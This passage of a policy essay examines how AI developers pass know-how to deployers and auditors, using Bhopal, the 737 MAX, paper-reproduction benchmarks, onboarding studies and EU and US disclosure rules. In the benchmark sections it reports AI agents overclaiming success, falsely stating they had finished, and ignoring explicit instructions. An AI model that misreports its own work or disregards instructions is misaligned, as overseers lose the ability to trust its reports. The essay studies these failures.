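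The low weight Szulanski gives to the source's motivation is an especially poor guide to AI, because he chose companies that had strong incentives to spread good practices and were already trying to. The source and recipient also belonged to the same company, whereas an AI developer and its auditor are separate organizations, and the developer may lose sales if the audit goes badly. The finding about absorptive capacity applies more easily to AI because it doesn't depend on how willing the developer is to help.

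Recipients often want to change a practice to suit their circumstances. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski analysed 122 transfers within companies and found, contrary to their expectations, that adapting a practice made it harder to transfer across borders. One possible reason is that a recipient that has changed a practice can no longer compare its version with the original when something goes wrong. A deployer might therefore do better to get a developer's safeguards working unchanged before adjusting them, though it will often have to adjust them eventually, as the invented pharmacy did with its filter.

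### Know-how lost at Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, owned just over half of the Indian affiliate that ran a pesticide plant in Bhopal. The parent supplied process designs and manuals, and trained Indian staff at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, which handled the same toxic chemical, methyl isocyanate. Americans also provided on-site support at Bhopal in its early years.

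The plant lost money, and its managers cut costs. By 1984 they had roughly halved the crew of the methyl isocyanate unit, and many of the people trained at the start had left. Newer operators had much less training, and some had trouble reading the manuals, which were in English. An American safety team had warned about high staff turnover when it inspected the plant in 1982.

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate at a plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank, and the escaping gas killed thousands of people in the city. According to the operating manual, staff had to keep the chemical close to 0°C, but the refrigeration unit had been off for months. A tower for burning escaping gas was also out of service because a piece of its pipe had yet to be replaced.

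Most of these failures had little to do with tacit knowledge. The cooling rule was written down, and a manager needed no special skill to understand it. The plant lacked the money to follow the manual and enough experienced people to insist on it.

Judgement did matter in the control room. At about 11 pm an operator who had just come on shift saw that the tank pressure was 10 pounds per square inch. He didn't worry because that was within the normal range, but about 40 minutes earlier it had been 2 pounds. Other workers noticed the gas stinging their eyes and treated it as one of the plant's usual small leaks, to deal with after a tea break. Somebody with years on the unit might have recognised the danger in the rising pressure. The designers could also have turned that judgement into a procedure by adding an alarm for when the pressure rose too quickly.

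In September 1984, less than three months before the Bhopal disaster, a Union Carbide safety survey at the company's West Virginia plant raised the possibility of a runaway reaction in the methyl isocyanate tanks. The company did not send the survey to India, and later explained that the two plants used different cooling systems. Sending it would have cost almost nothing, but nobody can say whether the managers at Bhopal would have acted on it, since they were already ignoring the manual.

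The causes of the Bhopal disaster remain in dispute. Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately put water in the tank, while others believe the water came from workers washing out pipes. Union Carbide and its Indian affiliate also had legal reasons to blame each other. On either account, the plant had lost much of the know-how it had received. A deployer can lose know-how in the same way if the three people who trained with the developer leave, and the developer may not find out.

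### Know-how withheld on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot input when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly.

Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. In 2016 Boeing asked the US Federal Aviation Administration to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed. The officials who decided on pilot training did not know that Boeing had by then extended the software to work at lower speeds.

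A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials responsible for training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

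Boeing withheld knowledge about MCAS that it could have shared. It could have described what the system did in a paragraph, and it sent airlines a description within two weeks of the first crash. An AI developer could do something similar by adding a filter that silently rewrites some answers and leaving it out of the documentation, because customers who knew about the filter would want to repeat their tests.

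The paragraph did not prevent the second crash. Boeing had also reminded pilots of an existing procedure for switching off the electric motors that move part of the tail. The Ethiopian crew switched them off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand, and they turned the motors back on. Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed. When the Federal Aviation Administration cleared the MAX to fly again in 2020, it required both software changes and simulator training. Pilots had needed the withheld fact, but they had also needed practice in using it and a system that required less of them.

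### How far the comparison with AI holds

Recipients of an AI model avoid one of the laser builders' problems, because the model's weights can be copied perfectly. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it work or explain the failure, and gave up. A licensee may still get different behaviour from the model because it uses other instructions, settings or connected tools, but the developer can send those as files too. If the two systems' behaviour still differs, staff can compare the files line by line, which isn't possible with a manual technique such as greasing a thread.

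Distance also matters less for AI testing. Checkhov had to be in Glasgow to handle the thread and the clamp, whereas an AI tester works on a screen that a colleague can watch from another continent. Telephone calls were already helping the laser spread in 1971. But remote help still takes experts' time, and the inventor who lost a year's development work would mainly have saved on travel by helping remotely. The Glasgow leader was sure that Checkhov had to be in the room, though he never tried working with him remotely.

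AI changes quickly, which makes its know-how harder to transfer. Glasgow needed about a year from the first visit to the first success, and a developer may replace a model in less time. The savings that Teece found when a supplier repeated a transfer also depend on the technology staying much the same. But skills that aren't tied to one model should still be useful when the model changes, just as Glasgow's technique worked on an American crystal.

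AI developers only partly understand their models, so the laser is a better guide than an established chemical process. One laser builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. In such a field, on-site support can pass on habits that work for unknown reasons, as well as useless ones, such as insisting on exact electrodes. It can't pass on a warning about a danger the developer hasn't discovered.

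The most worrying difference between building lasers and testing AI is that a failed laser is obvious. A laboratory without the know-how had a machine that didn't work, so it knew to ask for help. An unskilled AI tester usually finds too little danger, which looks like good news. The Glasgow group had a similar problem, since mistakes in measuring Q nearly always make the reading too low. They kept trying because Moscow had reported a higher number. An auditor who is the first to test a new model for some ability has no earlier result to compare against, and a deployer whose filter passes an easy test has no reason to ask for help.

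A developer could give recipients a clearer signal by supplying test cases with known answers. For example, it could send an auditor a model in which its staff had planted a weakness, and see whether the auditor found it. The developer would have to be sure of the answers, though. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying to get a high reading from a crystal that couldn't give one.

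## Tests of how much a written account conveys

Collins's laser study couldn't show how much a reader could do with a full and honest account. Machine-learning researchers have come closer to measuring this by giving a published paper to a person, or to an AI agent that can write and run code by itself, and seeing whether the reader can rebuild the work. Other researchers prepare people to use an AI system and then measure how well those people work with it.

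### Rebuilding 255 papers by hand

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, reviewed his attempts to implement 255 papers, mostly for a software library he was writing. He wrote all the code himself and left out any paper whose authors' code he had seen before he succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some leeway on the numbers. For example, if the authors reported that a method was 700 times faster, 300 times was close enough.

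He reproduced 162 papers, or 64 per cent. One of them took him four and a half years, on and off. He then recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with whether he could reproduce it. The table gives his results for three of the ten. "Settings" are the values a researcher chooses before training, such as how much the model changes in response to each error. Pseudocode is an outline of a program written for people to read.

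| Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Settings specified | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| Settings not specified | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Pseudocode almost as detailed as a program | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| No pseudocode | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| Pseudocode in terse steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Authors answered questions | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| Authors did not answer questions | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Papers with a terse list of steps did worse than papers with no pseudocode at all. Raff thinks this is because readers of such a list have to keep turning to other parts of the paper for the details. A developer's one-page incident checklist could have the same fault. But authors may be more likely to write a list when the method is complicated, and Raff's figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

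The best predictor of whether he could reproduce a paper was how many times he had to read it before he thought he had implemented all of it. He reproduced all 45 papers that needed one reading, but only 14 of the 75 that needed six or more. This is partly circular, because he had more reason to reread a paper when his implementation wasn't working. The hardest papers to read were also three to six pages shorter on average than the others, so some of their authors had probably cut details to fit a page limit.

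The widest gap in the table, from 4 to 85 per cent, is between authors who didn't answer Raff's questions and authors who did. Some of this gap may not be due to the answers. Authors who reply to strangers may also write clearer papers or have sounder results, and Raff suggests that getting a reply may have made him try harder. He also counted any reply from any author, whether or not it helped. Even so, the gap is wide enough that the answers may have had a large effect.

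The authors answered Raff by email, so they could put whatever they told him into words. Most of it was probably relational knowledge in Collins's sense, which the authors left out because they didn't know what a reader would need. Raff's recollections fit this. He didn't record why he failed at the time, but he remembers unclear notation, missing steps and derivations, and small unstated details that made a big difference. The authors could have fixed all of these in the text. But someone who fails because they lack a skill may not realize it, and may blame a gap in the paper instead.

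These results all come from one reader. Raff reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and none of the ten on fairness or on Bayesian statistics. He warns against reading much into this, because he isn't an expert in every topic he tried. This is a small example of absorptive capacity, since someone with different training might have had the opposite results. Some of the older methods were also so well known that he could learn them from lecture notes, which makes their papers look more informative than they were.

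### AI agents as readers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a later study from OpenAI, used AI agents in place of the human reader. The agents had to rebuild the experiments in 20 papers from the 2024 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, without looking at the original code. Each agent had to hand in a program, which the researchers ran on a fresh machine to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in.

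PaperBench grades each attempt to replicate a paper using a rubric written with one of that paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, arranged under headings, and each requirement receives either no marks or full marks. A heading's score is the weighted average of the scores under it. If a heading has two requirements with weights of 3 and 1, and the agent meets only the heavier one, the heading scores 75 per cent. An AI judge marks the attempts because a human expert needs tens of hours to mark each one.

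The best agent in the main test, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2 per cent, and the other four models scored less than 10 per cent. The researchers also recruited eight people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts reached 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, against 26.6 per cent for o1. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

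A low score doesn't prove that the paper lacked information, because the reader may have run out of time or given up. Most of the models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. When the researchers prevented o1 from stopping early and prompted it to work in small steps, its score on the full test rose from 13.2 to 24.4 per cent. The papers were the same, so o1 had previously left much of their content unused.

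PaperBench also can't show what a paper conveys by itself. The researchers rejected papers that lacked enough detail to rebuild the work. They then asked each remaining paper's authors to clear up ambiguities, and gave the answers to both agents and people in a written addendum. So these readers started with the kind of help Raff had to ask for by email. Running the same agents with and without the addendum would measure how much those answers help, but the published scores come from readers who had it.

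### What agents could do by 2026

Agents have improved a great deal since then, though how much depends on the version of PaperBench. In the lighter version, Code-Dev, the judge reads the agent's code but nobody runs it. Qwen, the AI group of the Chinese company Alibaba, published Code-Dev scores for several models in the Qwen3.8 model card in August 2026. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the full test to compare OpenAI's coding agent Codex with AiScientist, their own team of specialised agents.

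| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Dev (judge reads the code) | o1: 43.4% | Qwen3.8-Max: 93.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.5%; Claude Fable 5: 88.8% |
| Full test (researchers run the code) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 21.0% | AiScientist with GLM-5: 33.7%; Codex with GPT-5.5: 29.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the Code-Dev scores come from newer models than the full scores and the teams used different AI judges. Authors had also put code for almost all the papers online, and a model trained since may have learned from it. The full-test results also vary widely between papers. Codex scored 57 per cent on one and 1.5 per cent on another.

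With those reservations, agents now seem able to fill many of the gaps that Raff needed an author to fill. Given a paper and its addendum, they can write code that meets nearly all of the rubric's code requirements. They know the field's usual conventions, so leaving out a routine step matters less than before. In the break-even rule, a capable agent lowers *d*, the help a reader still needs after reading the document, without lengthening the document.

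The agents had more trouble with the experiments themselves. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions, so good code does not guarantee a matching result. Chen and colleagues point out that a disappointing number may appear only after hours of work, and that the cause could be a misread paper, badly prepared data, a wrong setting or a fault in the machine. An auditor who gets an unexpected score has to diagnose it in the same way.

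AiScientist also has to pass knowledge between its own agents, because they take turns and each has to learn what the previous ones did. They keep plans, logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files. When the researchers removed these files, the PaperBench score fell by 6.4 points, and the effect was greatest when agents were refining work they had already begun. Full records of failed attempts are easy for a developer to keep, and an auditor could use them in the same way.

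### Where the authors' files help

A developer can hand over its code as well as a description. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on papers with different amounts of supporting material. It used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and selected one published result from each for the agents to match. Four agents tried every paper once.

| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
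|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

These are three different sets of papers, and those without code may be harder to reproduce for other reasons. Salunkhe and colleagues also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and stronger agents would probably have done better. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the published number, and the researchers can't say whether the agent, the hardware or chance was responsible.

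The failures are more informative when the agents had every file they needed. Some of these agents measured the wrong file, which happened in 38 attempts across all the papers. Stronger agents did this about as often as weaker ones. For seven papers, the model card or a settings file disagreed with the paper about a setting. A licensee who downloads a model with several versions and two inconsistent documents has the same problem. More skill may not solve it, but the developer could by checking its own files against each other.

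The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to rebuild a method from the text without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that succeeded usually tested a piece of the method first against a figure from the paper. Raff similarly found that papers with more tables were easier to reproduce, but papers with more graphs weren't. He suspects that tables help because they give the reader exact numbers to aim for. The developer of a safety test could therefore publish the final result along with a few intermediate ones, such as the score a tester should expect on the first ten tasks.

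Agents were also poor judges of their own success. They claimed to have matched the published result in 128 attempts, but the AI judge that checked their logs found 73 successes overall. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. These agents knew which paper they were trying to match and could read its figures, whereas the first auditor to test a new model has no published figure to compare against.

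### Reading a sentence and missing its importance

A reader can have the right information and still not see what it is for. The Russian technology site iXBT gives an example in *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), its report on a study in which AI agents tried to reproduce 14 astronomy papers. In one paper, astronomers had estimated a distance of about 2.70 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is roughly 3,260 light years). The study's researchers ran 12 versions of the analysis, varying how they selected stars, which parts of the sky they left out and whether they corrected a small bias in the measurements. The answers ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one version matched the original estimate.

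The paper stated the correction that the agents needed, but they didn't recognise that it affected the result until they ran the analysis and saw the difference. This is another case of mismatched salience, although here the astronomers had written the detail down. They could have added a sentence on why it mattered, and a developer can do the same for the settings of a safety test. A list of 40 settings is much more useful if the developer marks the three that change the result. The researchers also found ambiguities in 11 of the 13 *Nature* papers in their sample, so missing or unclear information was a common problem too.

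Reproduction tests leave out most of the judgement that went into the original work, because the authors have already chosen the question and found a method that works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test meant to include that judgement. Researchers at Princeton and their collaborators took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the agents' ideas impressed the reviewers, but the agents dropped those ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how often to seek a review.

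The evidence is limited to two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result still fits the division between facts, procedures and judgement. Agents were good at turning a described procedure into code but bad at deciding when an idea deserved more work. An auditor faces the same kind of decision when a model does not show a dangerous ability and the auditor must choose whether to keep trying.

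### Preparing people to use an AI system

A deployer's staff need to know when to rely on the system, but they rarely have to rebuild anything. Several studies have examined what helps them learn when to rely on it.

Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it for, and what its "point of view" was. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they ask for, such as whether that colleague tends to call borderline cases cancer.

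A developer could put most of these answers in a model card, but some of the requests in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (Lee, Choo and Thilarajah, 2024) went beyond what a document can provide. The researchers showed 12 health professionals and four students introductory material for a system that assesses stroke patients' rehabilitation. Besides performance figures, the participants wanted benchmarks for comparison, an account of the practical benefits, and a chance to try the system. Interviews like these show what people think they need, but not whether getting it improves their decisions.

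*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) measured the decisions of online workers who had an AI system to help them answer questions that required combining several facts. Beforehand, the workers practised on examples chosen to show where the system was reliable. The method for choosing them assumes that people judge a new case by the most similar example they remember, and it picks a small set of examples that covers as many cases as possible. Workers who drew the right lessons from the practice did better afterwards. Those workers may have been more able or more attentive to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone who practised with everyone who didn't.

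Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) made comparisons of that sort in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searched past decisions for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in a plain-language rule, such as "don't rely on the AI for motorways at night". In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road pictures, and in the other they answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot.

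All participants first saw a card describing the AI and how well it performed, much like a short model card. Some got nothing more. Others trained by practising on examples of each rule and getting feedback on their mistakes. Another group had no training but saw a recommendation beside each case about whether to rely on the AI.

On the traffic-light task, training raised accuracy by about 5 per cent compared with the card alone, without slowing people down. Recommendations without training made people slower and less accurate. Training made no clear difference on the multiple-choice questions, possibly because people could judge the chatbot's explanations of its answers for themselves.

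The traffic-light result is close to the most relevant comparison here, because two groups got advice about the same weaknesses in different forms and only the group that practised did better. Software ran the exercises, which shows that practice doesn't always need a teacher. A developer could therefore share such exercises as easily as any other tool. The developer of an open-weight model could build similar ones from a file of labelled answers.

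However, the benefit was small, and the task was far simpler than most safety work. Participants could learn the rules in one sitting, and the researchers tested them straight afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether a moderator would remember such lessons a month later, or whether the lessons would still apply after an update that changed the model's weaknesses. It also doesn't show how much the card helped, because everyone saw it. To measure that, the researchers would have had to give people different cards, or none, and compare their decisions.

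### A more direct test

None of these studies compares readers who have only documents with readers who also have a colleague beside them. Raff came closest, but he didn't choose at random which authors would reply. A direct test for auditors could use one model in which the developer has planted a weakness. An experimenter would randomly assign auditors to receive the complete documents alone, the documents and a telephone number, or the documents and a week with the developer's staff. Every group would need the same access to the model and to confidential files, so that only the help differed.

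Such an experiment would need many auditors. Suppose half of those with documents alone find the weakness, and three-quarters of those with on-site support do. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, the experimenter would need about 58 auditors in each group, or 174 across the three groups. Each auditor would be away from other work for a week or more, and the developer would have to host the 58 who receive on-site support.

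AI agents would be much cheaper test readers than people. An experimenter could give hundreds of copies of an agent the same system card, remove one section at a time, and see which omissions make the agents fail when they try to run a safety test. Giving the agents the developer's written answers to their questions would then show how much technical assistance helps. The results would only partly apply to people, because an agent may already know conventions that a new auditor doesn't, and may miss things that any experienced tester would notice. A developer could still use the results to decide which missing paragraphs to write first.

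## What developers must hand over, and what their documents contain

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires developers, and the firms that build on their models, to pass on certain information. Legislators rewrote parts of these rules in July 2026.

The rules depend on who supplies whom. Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, a software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The software firm and the supermarket both use the model, so both are deployers in the ordinary sense. But the Act calls only the supermarket a "deployer", and calls the software firm the "provider" of the tool.

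### Duties under the AI Act

The Act treats recruitment tools as high-risk, so the software firm must supply the supermarket with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, lists their contents. The firm must state the tool's purpose, its accuracy and how the firm measured that accuracy. It must describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that could lower the accuracy or endanger people's health, safety or rights, including through misuse that the firm could reasonably expect. The instructions must also cover how staff should oversee the tool, what maintenance it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

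Those are facts and procedures, but the article is vaguer about judgement. The firm must, "where applicable", include information that helps deployers interpret the tool's output, and it has to work out for itself what that phrase means.

The developer must also give the software firm documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires anyone who supplies a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) to give firms that plan to build on it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The documents must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, which include the tasks the model is for, its licence, its number of parameters, the largest input it accepts and the origin of its training data. Test results and known failures aren't on the list. The developer must record its tests and their results for the authorities,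 who can request them.

The law requires developers' documents to contain a minimum set of items and also to give customers a good understanding of the model. A regulator can check the items in minutes, but testing whether a customer understands the model would take something like the experiments that Mozannar and colleagues ran.

Article 25(4) requires more than documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the software firm and the developer must agree in writing on the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the firm needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment named AI models among the supplies that need such an agreement, and added fines for breaches. For high-risk uses, technical assistance is therefore becoming something a developer can owe by law. The article defines how much assistance is owed only by reference to the "generally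 acknowledged state of the art". As with Arora's licences, help is hard to specify in a contract, so an agreement may promise a named contact and a response time, which a court can verify, but very little about the quality of the answers.

A firm can also become a provider without meaning to. If the supermarket starts ranking applicants with a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker must help it comply. The amendment specifies what this help includes. The additions marked in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* include "known limitations and failure modes" and targeted access for testing. But the maker doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified, probably in as little as a sentence in the terms of use, that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

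| Duty | Who owes what | Main exemptions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system gives its deployers instructions for use | Systems already on the market, unless their design changes significantly | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 53(1)(b) | Developer of a general-purpose model gives documents to firms building on it | Open-source models without "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
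| Article 25(4) | Provider of a high-risk system and its supplier agree in writing on information and help | Open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models | Same dates as Article 13 |

### Delays and exemptions

As of December 2026, only the duty in Article 53 is in force. The other two were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The law firm Arendt notes that the extra two years for older general-purpose models come from the original Act.

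Enforcement has started slowly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of the most advanced models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission's AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice.

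The exemption for older systems could last a long time. If the software firm launches its recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies without the required instructions for as long as the design stays the same. Firms tend to update AI products often, so many will lose the exemption, but the firm has a reason to argue that each update is minor. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment also lets the Commission reduce some duties where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it moves AI in machinery into the separate rules for machines.

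The Act treats open-weight models inconsistently. Article 53 exempts a developer from documenting a model for other firms if it publishes the model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 25(4) exempts open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. So the developer of a small open-weight model doesn't have to document it for other firms under Article 53, but on a literal reading of Article 25(4) it needs a written agreement with every firm that puts the model into a high-risk system, including firms it doesn't know about.

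The invented pharmacy chain would probably receive nothing under either article. Its model could easily be below the threshold, and an assistant that answers customers' questions may not count as high-risk unless the law classes it as a medical device. The chain would then have to rely on whatever the developer chose to publish.

The amendment also relaxed a rule about the people who read these documents. Firms previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now have to take measures to support their staff's learning, but don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Legislators wanted to spare small firms the burden. If Cohen and Levinthal are right that people learn from outside information largely through what they already know, the change may make the required documents less useful to those firms.

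### The Model Documentation Form

Developers can show that they comply with Article 53 by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Most of the leading developers signed it, but Meta refused that summer, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code's transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, with crosses marking who receives each item. Firms that build on the model receive their items without having to ask, while the EU's AI Office and the national authorities must request theirs and give a legal basis and a purpose.

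| Information | Firms building on the model | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses, and the acceptable use policy | Unprompted | On request |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer cleaned it | Unprompted | On request |
| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | Unprompted | Not sent |
| Number of parameters | A range, unprompted | A range for national authorities and a figure for the AI Office, on request |
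| How the training worked, and why the developer chose that design | Not sent | On request |
| Checks for bias and unsuitable material in the data | Not sent | On request |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Not sent | On request |
| Safety test results, known failures and safeguards | No field | No field |

Some of this division makes sense, since a firm building a recruitment tool has little need to know how much electricity the developer used. Other parts are harder to defend. The pathologists in the *Hello AI* interviews wanted to know what an AI system's designers had optimised it for. The form has a field for that, but only authorities receive the answer. A firm that wants to avoid discriminating against applicants would also want to know how the developer looked for bias in the data.

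The last row of the table matters most for safety. On the form, developers report energy use to two significant figures but have nowhere to record how often their safeguards fail. This is partly because the form covers basic documentation for all general-purpose models. The Code covers safety tests of the most advanced models in a separate chapter, which also has rules on access for outside evaluators. However, that chapter's documents go to the AI Office, and the software firm still doesn't receive the test results.

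The software firm can ask for them. The Code's *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers who sign to publish contact details for such requests. They also promise to supply any additional information a firm needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, though they can still protect trade secrets. This could be more useful than the form itself. Raff did far better with papers whose authors answered his questions, which is a similar kind of help. But Raff knew where he was stuck, while a firm that doesn't know a model gives worse answers to questions in Polish will not think to ask about it.

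### Information that has to pass through several firms

Developers should therefore send firms some information without being asked. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) calls information "push" if the supplier sends it unasked and "pull" if the customer requests it. Push works better when the customer may not know the information exists, for example after an update that changes the model's behaviour. Pull works better when the need arises from the customer's own situation, such as an incident it is investigating. On this reasoning, the Code should have developers disclose known failures unasked, but it leaves customers to request that information.

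The paper is a legal and policy analysis of Article 25(4) and has no data on what firms send one another. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input, but they are not responsible for its conclusions.

Much of it concerns supply chains longer than the one with the supermarket. A recruitment tool may run on an assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's model. An AI agent may combine several models and call a search engine, and the search company does not know that its service is part of a recruitment tool. The wording of Article 25(4) suggests that the software firm needs a separate agreement with each supplier. Schnurr thinks this is unworkable, because the firm may not even know who all the suppliers are. He recommends that each company make agreements only with its direct suppliers, who then collect what they need from their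 own suppliers.

This is more practical, but information can disappear at every step. Suppose warnings have to pass from the developer to the assistant's maker, then to a cloud company and then to the software firm. If each sender passes on four warnings out of five, only about half reach the software firm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). This can happen even when the firms in the middle are careful, because the assistant's maker has to guess which facts about the model will matter for recruitment, a subject it may know nothing about. The engineers in von Hippel and Tyre's study had the same difficulty with circuit-board machines, and they solved it by driving to the factory.

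Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let other suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. Otherwise, he argues, strict duties might spread to ordinary web services and lead suppliers to withdraw useful products from areas such as medicine. The concern is reasonable, but the rule would also suit large suppliers, who could write the exclusion into their standard terms. To prevent abuse, he would not let the exclusion protect a supplier that has such a contract and knowingly accepted the high-risk use.

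His most useful contribution for safety is a list of what suppliers might hand over for each of the Act's requirements. It includes:

- what risks the supplier has looked for, and how far its testing went;
- events that could make the model's performance worse;
- weaknesses that attackers could exploit, and the patches for them;
- serious incidents that other customers have had with the same model;
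- logs from the supplier's own machines.

Most of these are facts the supplier already has, so the obstacle is willingness to share them, not tacit skill. A customer can't discover an incident at another customer's firm by testing, however skilled its staff are. It also can't retrieve logs from a model that runs on the developer's machines, although the Act requires it to keep the logs under its control. Schnurr suggests sending details too sensitive for a customer, such as an unpatched weakness, to a regulator or a trusted third party who can vouch for the supplier, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this.

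The agreements may be weakest after an accident. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report and investigate serious incidents, but it doesn't require the provider's suppliers to help with the investigation, so any duty to help has to come from the written agreement. As Schnurr notes, voluntary cooperation can break down when it matters most, because each company may be worried about liability. Union Carbide and its Indian affiliate were in that position after Bhopal.

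### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead requires developers to publish a report when they release a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The report must include the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

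The reports under SB 53 are public, so licensees and auditors can read them without a contract, and the law has no exemption for open-weight models. But it covers fewer models than the European rules and concentrates on catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, so a firm worried about biased rankings of job applicants may find nothing relevant in the reports. The law also doesn't require developers to help anyone use their models safely.

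Other state laws add narrower disclosure rules. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. In Texas, a law that also took effect in January 2026 lets the attorney general demand a description of an AI system's known limitations after a complaint. That information goes to an investigator, and probably comes too late to help the deployer.

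### What model cards contain

Before these laws, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every released model come with a standard record of one or two pages. The record would cover the model's intended use, the data behind it, its test results and its ethical risks, along with caveats and recommendations. The central idea was to report accuracy separately for different groups of people, since a good average can hide a high error rate for one of them. The paper's worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments.

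Each of those programs has one task, so a short table can show how well it works and for whom. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, and leading developers have responded with system cards that run to a hundred pages or more. That length leaves room for many tests but makes it harder for a shopkeeper to find the page they need.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, checked which sections of the standard model card developers had filled in on 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. About 74 per cent of the cards described the training, but only about 17 per cent had a section on limitations, 15 per cent had one on evaluation and 2 per cent covered environmental impact. Fewer than half of the models on the site had a card, but those that did accounted for most of the downloads.

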